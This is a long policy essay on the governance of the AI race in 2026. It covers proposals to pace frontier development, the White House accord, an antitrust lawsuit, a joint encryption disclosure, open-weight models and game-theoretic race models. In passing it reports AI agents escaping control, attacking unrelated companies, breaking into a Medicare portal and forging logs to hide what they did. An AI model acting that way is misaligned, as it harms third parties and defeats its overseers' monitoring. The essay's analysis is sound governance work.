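Amodei proposed a longer slowdown in September. In 2023, when others called for a pause, he thought the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that he changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked companies that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

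His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

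Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the call. All four endorsed the general aim of slowing down, but none specified a pace.

### An accord at the White House

On 29 September President Trump brought the heads of the big technology companies to the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Musk's xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a set of voluntary safety commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

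The commitments centred on independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described them as only "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord was the 2026 event most like the ceremony of June 2000. In both cases, a president gathered the rivals, gave them a share of the prestige and left them free to work as fast as before. The accord went further by including promises about safety, which Collins and Venter had not made. It came 17 days after Altman backed Amodei's call for limits on the pace of AI development.

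### Amodei's second plan

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for frontier AI companies. The law would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

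The most concrete part is the speed limit, under which a company that had built a much stronger model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version and delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. These figures come from *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on Reuters.

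The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is a rough measure of the employees' argument, because it suggests how much longer Anthropic is willing to wait if its competitors have to wait too. But the company may also have started with a short wait because the rule is new.

Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every 120 days and needs each one to start building the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 50 to 75 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

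| Measure in 2026 | Who took or would take part | What it delays | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Employees of several companies | Nothing yet | – |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI alone | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Nothing | – |
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic alone | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
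| Anthropic's own speed limit | Anthropic alone | Use of a new frontier model to improve the next | 14 days |
| Amodei's proposed law | All frontier companies | Use of a much stronger model to build the next | 60 to 90 days |

The delays that companies had actually accepted by early December were all ones they had imposed on themselves.

### "Regulatory capture" and the case for speed

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). In August he had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries do well under safety regulation.

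Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A rule that keeps everyone in their present order benefits the leader. Karpf thinks unrestrained competition between AI companies is dangerous, but he does not want them to police themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had also warned Washington about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that companies with closed models would gain from stricter scrutiny of open ones.

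However, a wait that applies to much stronger models would affect the leading company first, and Anthropic has already delayed its own training. OpenAI also does not seem to want every rule it could get. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to its efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. Those efforts make simple regulatory capture a less convincing explanation, but they also make OpenAI's public support for restraint harder to trust.

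A rule can help the leading company and still make a disaster less likely, so Amodei's motives don't determine whether his plan is good. It would help more to know who decides that a model is "much stronger", and whether smaller companies would have to wait too.

The best argument against slowing down is that if AI can bring cures forward, people will die because of the delay. Venter said the same of the public genome project. Amodei makes part of this argument himself, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. His answer is that progress would still be fast and that the time gained would prevent something worse. Nobody can reliably weigh the benefits of speed against the dangers, because both depend on systems that do not exist yet.

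A lot of money is also at risk. Axios estimated that about 40 per cent of the US stock market depended on expectations about AI, and that a third of American wealth was in the same shares. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". An agreement among American companies cannot resolve that objection.

### What antitrust law allows

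Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned "antitrust issues" when he signed the employees' letter in July. In September Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult, and he asked for a narrow waiver to let competitors hold certain conversations about safety. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

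On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company (now called SpaceXAI) in a federal court in California (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They sued under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. The subscribers say the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which left customers with less for their money. They want a jury trial, an order to stop the conduct and three times their losses in damages.

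Their lawyers argue that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. The lawyers have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

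The subscribers' case has weaknesses. American courts require proof of an agreement, not just evidence that several companies like the same idea. Anthropic made its promise about evaluators on its own, and letting in evaluators does not necessarily slow a product down. Lehane's remark may help the subscribers more, depending on what the companies had been working on. The subscribers may also find it hard to show that customers lost anything, because OpenAI had released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month.

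If the subscribers could prove an agreement, the companies might lose even if they meant well. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work, but the court did not accept that competition itself was the problem. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. The drug companies in the SNP Consortium had an easier case because they had agreed to produce more data and give it away.

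Competitors may still lobby the government together. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the subscribers don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The employees' letter made only that kind of request. Amodei's November plan also fits the law better than a private pact would, because companies that obey a compulsory waiting period have not made an agreement with each other.

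In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from the regulators. With guidance, companies would know which conversations the government does not intend to challenge, which might be enough for them to share safety test results. Private customers could still sue, as these subscribers did.

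Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and think safety talks can go ahead without one. They may be right about talks on testing or security, but a limit on how fast each company improves its models is much closer to what the Sherman Act forbids. An American waiver would also not protect companies in Europe, and Constantin notes that there is nobody to ask for an equivalent there.

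### Two discoveries and one announcement

In the first week of December, the two leading rivals coordinated over encryption. Most encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. If someone finds a faster way to solve one of these problems, the encryption that relies on it becomes less secure.

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, called for an immediate move to newer encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, the NSA and other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced a different, theoretical attack on some of the newer encryption methods. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), even security experts struggled to tell how bad the news was, and the price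 of Bitcoin plunged.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement to calm people down. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. The newer US encryption standards do not have these weaknesses, and both companies will move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

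As in June 2000, two rivals with separate results made one announcement, the government helped decide the timing, and neither side claimed to have won. Anthropic and OpenAI settled whose name should come first by each putting its own first in the version it published.

Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, probably for security. As a result, outsiders can't work out who was first, and the companies' supporters have nothing to argue about. By contrast, Celera and the public project had to publish their genomes within months, and their scientists then argued for years about who had done what.

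The two companies had a stronger reason to cooperate than the genome scientists did. If either had published its method, it could have put the whole internet at risk, including both companies. They had found weaknesses separately, which suggested that others soon would too, so keeping quiet could only help for a while. Neither company lost a product by withholding the results.

Secrecy makes the announcement hard to check. Celera also announced results that outsiders could not see, and those results turned out weaker than they had sounded. Governments, however, have been able to examine this discovery. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that it was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

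The two companies promised to restrict access to the findings and to make it harder for their models to help develop attacks. They did not agree to do less research, and they defended the testing that had produced the discoveries. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. This is a serious argument against a slowdown, because a hostile government might have found the weaknesses first if the companies had stopped improving their models in the summer.

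It works less well for AI as a whole. Defenders who know a code is weak can replace it with a better one that already exists, but when OpenAI's agents escaped, there was no better method of control to switch to.

### The genome mechanisms among AI companies

Ari Patrinos brokered the truce between Collins and Venter in his living room and told almost nobody. That secrecy helped, but antitrust law rules out most of it for AI executives. If competitors met in secret to discuss how fast to improve their products, they would give the subscribers' lawyers much better evidence than a public essay does.

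A government host would make such a meeting safer, but the companies might not trust one. The Trump administration has used a power over AI companies that Patrinos did not have over Celera. It forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026, and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded an industry organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that three of them began using it in April 2026 to share information about Chinese competitors who were copying their models. This was easy to agree on because it protected all three companies without slowing any of them down.

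The current administration, like Clinton in 2000, wants the rival companies to cooperate. After the encryption statement, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called cooperation essential to America's commercial leadership and security, and reminded the companies of the accord they had signed. But he and Bessent want the United States to stay ahead, so this pressure makes a truce more likely but a slowdown less likely.

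Investors' views are less clear. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), both companies were preparing in early September to sell shares to the public, and had to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while convincing governments that their models were safe. Anthropic has since sold its shares at $83. On the morning it announced its training delay and the 14-day wait, they rose about 8 per cent to $98.85, whereas Celera's had fallen 10 per cent on the day of the truce. Investors may have thought the delay would cost Anthropic little, or that Amodei's law would protect it from competitors. One morning's trading can't show which, but it suggests that a company can announce a modest delay without alarming its shareholders.

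The sums at stake are also far larger than the $855 million Celera raised by selling shares. Karpf writes that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. That number is a sales pitch, but a company will be much less willing than Celera was to give up a lead if it half believes the pitch.

The public genome scientists mainly wanted credit. AI companies can still share credit, as the encryption statement showed, but they also want customers, computing power and the best model to build the next one with, and a president can't give these to every company at once.

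The genome race also had a finish line, which both sides could move by a few weeks, but the AI race has none. A company that accepts a tie today may fall behind within months when its rival releases its next model, so the companies would have to keep renewing the agreement while the prize grew. In the earlier bargaining example, if the prize and the value of a tie both double, the conflict has to do twice as much damage before the stronger side will settle.

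A deal also needs to include more than two companies. If each company has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, whatever the others do, there is an 81 per cent chance that two companies will both keep it, but only a 53 per cent chance that six will all keep it. In practice, a company that sees one rival cheat is more likely to cheat too. Outside evaluators could help by catching the first breach early, if they can report it to the other companies.

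An AI company that slows down has to leave some of its most valuable work undone and trust that its competitors are doing the same.

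## Open release and public projects in AI

The public genome project weakened Celera's business by giving its own data away. AI developers and governments can also give away what they produce, and some people want them to follow the genome project's example.

### The genome project as a model

Lilian Coral, who heads the technology programmes at the think tank New America, objects to comparing AI with nuclear weapons because she thinks the comparison encourages countries to hoard AI. In *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, published in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Coral (2024) proposes that the United States lead an international effort, as it did with the genome. Governments and companies would meet, as genome researchers did in Bermuda, to agree on rules for releasing large language models and keeping them open. Public money would pay for an open model for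 civic institutions.

Coral mentions Celera once, as a "complementary industry-led program". She leaves out the race and the fact that Celera's entry sped up the public project. The Bermuda Principles were already in force when the race began, so openness did not prevent it, though her readers could easily conclude that it did.

Coral also writes that governments agreed to the Bermuda rule, but the German and Japanese authorities did so only because the project's two main funders could threaten to exclude them. No two funders have similar leverage over AI companies. She does concede that AI has no clear endpoint and that much of the technology is already in use.

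One way to test such an analogy is to ask which features made the earlier form of governance work. Vermeer (2024) does this for four technologies in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report. His genetic case covers the voluntary halt to some DNA experiments in the 1970s and the later dispute over editing human embryos, but not the genome race, so the table adds a row for the genome sequence as it stood in 1998.

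| Technology | Security or safety risks | Military and civilian uses | High barriers to entry | Physical assets to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Internet | No | Yes | Falling over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Human genome sequence (added) | Few | No | Yes | Sequencing machines |

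Vermeer suggests that governments could treat low-risk AI like the Internet, funding research and leaving the standards to the people who build it, while something closer to nuclear controls may suit AI that is dangerous and needs rare hardware. The genome project was low-risk, like the Internet, so it is a reasonable model for the Māori speech software and crop-disease detectors that Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes, but a poor one for AI that can break into computers.

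### Cheaper models and closer followers

Developers usually open an AI model by publishing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model or train it further. This is less open than the public genome was. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the full recipe for the training data.

Open weights push prices down. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares two Chinese releases. In January 2025, DeepSeek R1 cost $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), while OpenAI's closest equivalent cost $60. The discount was much smaller for Kimi K3, released in July 2026. It cost $15, against $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it needed so many tokens that a standard set of tests cost only 29 per cent less to run.

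Shares in other Chinese developers fell most in the days around Kimi K3's release. Zhipu AI fell 35 per cent and MiniMax 17 per cent, while Alphabet and Meta fell 5 to 7 per cent. Other news was moving the markets, so nobody can say how much of this was due to Kimi. Taboga's plausible explanation is that customers buy a whole service, with software, support and legal guarantees, and free weights replace only part of it. Zhipu and MiniMax had little to sell besides their models. Celera's software and annotation likewise gave drug companies a reason to keep subscribing when much of the sequence was free.

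There is no sign that competition from cheaper or free models made any AI developer slow down. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, weekly use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The four leading US companies' closed models fell from 64 to 23 per cent of that use, but their own use still grew almost fortyfold. A few days after Kimi K3 came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it, though Anthropic may have planned this anyway.

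The chip maker Nvidia publishes its own free models and sells the hardware that AI developers need. Its quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. Like Perkin-Elmer in the genome race, it can profit no matter who is ahead.

Open weights also keep followers close to the leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each new open model's release a publicly available closed model first matched its score. The lag was 130 days for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in November 2026. By 3 December no open model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gaps are probably longer, because companies have stronger models they have not released.

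*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that models were closer to the frontier in 2026 than in 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes a cycle in which OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead during 2025 and an update to DeepSeek R1 soon closed most of the gap. Followers may gain simply from seeing the best work. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) argues from algorithm contests that visible solutions help other competitors make small improvements faster.

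### Can a leader afford to stop?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in their computing power and data, so more of them can work near the frontier. He saw a danger in this because a company needs a long lead to stop and make its system safe without being overtaken.

He gives the example of a control method that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the AI is finished. A company with a 93-day lead that stopped for six months would end up about three months behind the best open model, if that model's developers kept up their pace. The company's unreleased models would give it some extra time, and followers might slow down with no leader to learn from. But its closed rivals are nearer than the open ones and would overtake it sooner.

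Openness could also make developers less anxious to win. Bostrom points out that they have less reason to put speed before safety if they expect to share the benefits even when they lose. For this to work, they must believe that the winner will stay open. Funders of the public genome laboratories required them to release their data as a condition of funding. AI companies decide whether to be open one release at a time, and Mozilla uses a separate category for weights that a company has promised but not released.

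An economic model by Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows what complete openness might do. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if this reduces the danger by at least

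Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly cost of waiting for profits, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning the prize. The first term contains N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. With three labs, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month.

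If every lab publishes every finding immediately, none can get ahead, so the second term disappears. Each lab's research also moves all the labs forward together, so each lab has to weigh all the added danger against the time saved. The threshold drops to r, or 0.25 per cent, and the labs slow to the pace they would have chosen as a group. In Gan's example, the final stage of development takes 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 6. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from another group's scenario, so these numbers illustrate the argument and are not a forecast.

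AI is much less open than this. The leading companies keep their research private, and open-weight developers publish their models some time after finishing them. These releases add competitors but still leave a lead worth winning. In the same model of racing, adding a fourth lab raises the threshold from 8.3 to 10.6 per cent, so all the labs race harder.

The genome race was similarly only partly open, since only one side released its data as it went. Bostrom's warning fits this situation better than Gan's ideal case.

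### Pooling safety findings

Companies can share what they learn about safety without publishing their models. Bostrom thinks this "seems unambiguously good", provided it does not reveal too much else. Safety findings resemble the genetic variants that drug companies pooled in the SNP Consortium, because every company needs them and none depends on selling them. Outsiders may also be especially useful here, since Bostrom suggests that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because capability is easier to test.

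Incident reports are harder to pool. A drug company could join the consortium without revealing anything about its own drugs, but an AI company that explains how its agents escaped has to admit a failure, may attract lawsuits, and could show others how to repeat the escape. OpenAI did disclose the attack on Hugging Face, but Hugging Face could have reported it anyway. Companies might disclose more if they could report to a trusted body that removed names and dangerous details before sharing the lessons.

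The consortium's way of dividing the work may be easier to copy. Its members paid outside laboratories to make the map. AI companies could similarly pay independent researchers to study safety and publish the results. This would also raise fewer antitrust problems than a slowdown.

Better safety research might lead companies to speed up, though probably not enough to cancel the benefit. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if the racing labs kept the same speed. The labs instead raise the share of computing power they use for capability from 50 to 61 per cent, which offsets about a quarter of that reduction and leaves the risk at 66 per cent.

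### Publicly funded AI

A public AI project could compete on access, as the genome project did. It would only need to offer something free that people would otherwise pay for or go without, even if its models didn't match the best ones. According to Mozilla, a Swiss public consortium has trained a language model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. The non-profit Current AI has $400 million in commitments from backers including France and Google DeepMind. It plans to make its models free, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*.

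Other public projects aim to do frontier AI research. In early December 2026 seven European countries launched EFAI, a non-profit laboratory that will combine public computing time with €800 million of private money over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and says the laboratory is meant to reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. The French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) calls it a step for "sovereign" European research.

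The language around these projects is that of a race. At the same Paris gathering, eight European companies agreed to work together to "win the AI race", as Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) put it. President Emmanuel Macron said "we can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. The German innovation agency SPRIND wants three new frontier laboratories for Europe and has appealed to people who think they can "leapfrog the state of the art".

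EFAI probably has too little money to lead. The think tank CFG estimated that a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, would need €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years, about thirty times EFAI's initial funding. The public genome project, by contrast, had already spent about six times what Perkin-Elmer put into Celera.

A public AI laboratory would not need to be first. The genome scientists hurried partly because they feared patents, but a free AI model released a year after the best closed one still gives people access to everything it can do. The pressure to hurry would come from politicians who had funded the laboratory to win. A laboratory meant to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers would also have a reason to keep its best work within the country, and doing so would make it another competitor in the race.

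### When copying does harm

Nobody could do much direct damage with the published human genome, so the scientists who sequenced it wanted as many people as possible to have it. Many people did fear that employers and insurers would misuse genetic information, and Coral credits laws and ethics research with reducing that danger.

Some AI capabilities are different, because a model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as the software's owner. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that the best open model scores about as high on the research group Epoch AI's cybersecurity index as closed models did six to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model with today's best hacking ability in about half a year. A company that runs a closed model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and switch the model off. It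 can do none of this with a copy on someone else's computer, and whoever has that copy can train it to stop refusing requests.

Open models also benefit defenders. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that defenders can run these models on their own machines to look for weaknesses and respond to attacks, without depending on a few suppliers. This argument is strong when defenders can repair a flaw quickly, but much weaker when repairs take years, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods for attacking encryption.

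Governments can do little to control a model once its weights are public. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for years, but according to Vermeer, determined users obtained it anyway and American software companies lost sales. He warns against relying on any policy that depends on stopping software or model weights from spreading. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

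Delaying open release, as the SNP Consortium did, may be more practical than banning it. AI developers could hold back a model's weights until defenders had used the model to find and repair flaws, but the delay would last only until a competitor released an equally good model.

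## Competition between the United States and China over AI

The genome race was between an American company and a public project with laboratories in the United States, Britain, Japan, France, Germany and China, not between governments. Both sides answered in part to the same president, who could send his science adviser a note saying "fix it".

Nobody can send such a note to both Washington and Beijing. The United Nations can't force either government to act, because each has a veto in the Security Council. The Trump administration does not want a new body with that power. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in September 2026 that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Each government can give orders to its own AI companies, but an agreement between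 the two governments will last only as long as both prefer to keep it.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start official talks on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recall in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that an earlier meeting, in Geneva in 2024, had stalled. Later in 2024, however, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

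The attack on Hugging Face in July gave both governments a practical reason to talk. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models took part and tried to hide their activity by forging logs. If a similar swarm broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. One of Chen's sources said that American officials had suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks.

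Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported that officials discussed early warnings at meetings in New York before Xi's state visit to Washington. At the end of the visit, on 25 and 26 September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

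ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", and Stan reports that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. But China's State Council called it AI throughout.

The White House fact sheet does not define "incident", so a government could decide that an embarrassing event doesn't count as one. Even friendly governments can learn of incidents late. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the Australian government learned of it only in September.

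Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) worded the agreement slightly differently but gave no more detail. According to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which Xi had already proposed in Washington.

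The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most definite claim, describing an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it: that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the second probably would not. Neither version appeared in a written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 28 November 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

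At the same gathering in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump argued that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump told the other leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). But in early September the Chinese government had signed an American-backed G20 text that discourages rules written specifically for AI.

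The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. So far they have agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans involved in some military decisions. These agreements, like the genome truce, do not limit how fast either side works.

### How a shared danger changes a race

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote an early formal model of an AI race. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − s for the winner's s. Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − e, where e, or "enmity", is how much a team minds losing.

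Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and one leads by d. Let s be the leader's safety level, meaning the probability that its win avoids disaster, and let e be enmity, so that a team values its own safe win at 1, its rival's at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, which gives it an expected value of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It will therefore hold back as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − d, so the leader can stay ahead only if s is no higher than d/e. This makes the race most dangerous when the lead is small and enmity is high. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level can be only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5.

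In this model a disaster can't be worse than losing to a bitter enemy, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows it to be much worse. In the paper's model, two states each choose to race or to pause, which means slowing down for safety. The paper assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. A state that pauses may still build superintelligence first.

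The table gives a simplified example for two evenly matched states. A safe win is worth 100 and a safe loss is worth nothing. Each state has an even chance of winning if both make the same choice, and a state that races alone wins 80 per cent of the time. If a catastrophe is worth −100, racing alone is worth 0.8 × (0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 100) = 56.

| Choices | Value to the first state if a catastrophe costs 100 | If it costs 500 | If it costs 1,000 |
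|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| First state races, rival pauses | 56 | 8 | −52 |
| First state pauses, rival races | 8 | −40 | −100 |
| Both race | 27.5 | −32.5 | −107.5 |

At a cost of 100, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. At 500, each state should do whatever it expects the other to do. At 1,000, a state should pause even if its rival races. The best choice changes at costs of 150 and 750.

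If the states are unequal, another possibility is what Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The leader fears a catastrophe and pauses, but the follower sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing. Many American opponents of a pause expect China to do this.

The 15 per cent figure is an estimate based on surveys of AI researchers, 38 to 51 per cent of whom saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster such as human extinction. But a government's choice depends on what its leaders believe. If they think the risk is zero, racing is the better choice however bad a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that people are taking the danger more seriously, and cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll is weak evidence of what either government believes, especially China's, and a joint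 pause needs both governments.

The loser's payoff also matters a great deal. If losing the race safely is worth 50 instead of nothing, a joint pause becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds 25, rather than 150. A much smaller fear of catastrophe would be enough to make governments hold back if they expected to share in the benefits of a rival's AI.

Fudenberg and Koh, whose model of two companies appeared earlier, think their results might also apply to the United States and China. When the companies in their model cooperate, the one behind keeps racing until it draws level, while the leader waits for its rival or for safety research to catch up. This makes sense because only the most advanced AI adds to the danger. But cooperating this way would require the United States to give up its lead, which Bessent wants to keep.

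### Is there a race at all?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the race partly as a story that has taken hold in the United States. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches humans at most mental tasks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called for policies that speed up American innovation and slow rivals. Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

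Zuckerberg is not a neutral source, because his company would benefit from such policies. Trump's slogan implies that the loser gets nothing, the assumption that makes racing most attractive in the table. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

Chinese and American companies, however, are clearly competing hard. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion to reach superintelligence, and Chinese open models are close behind the best closed ones. It is much less clear that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first, or would take large risks to do so.

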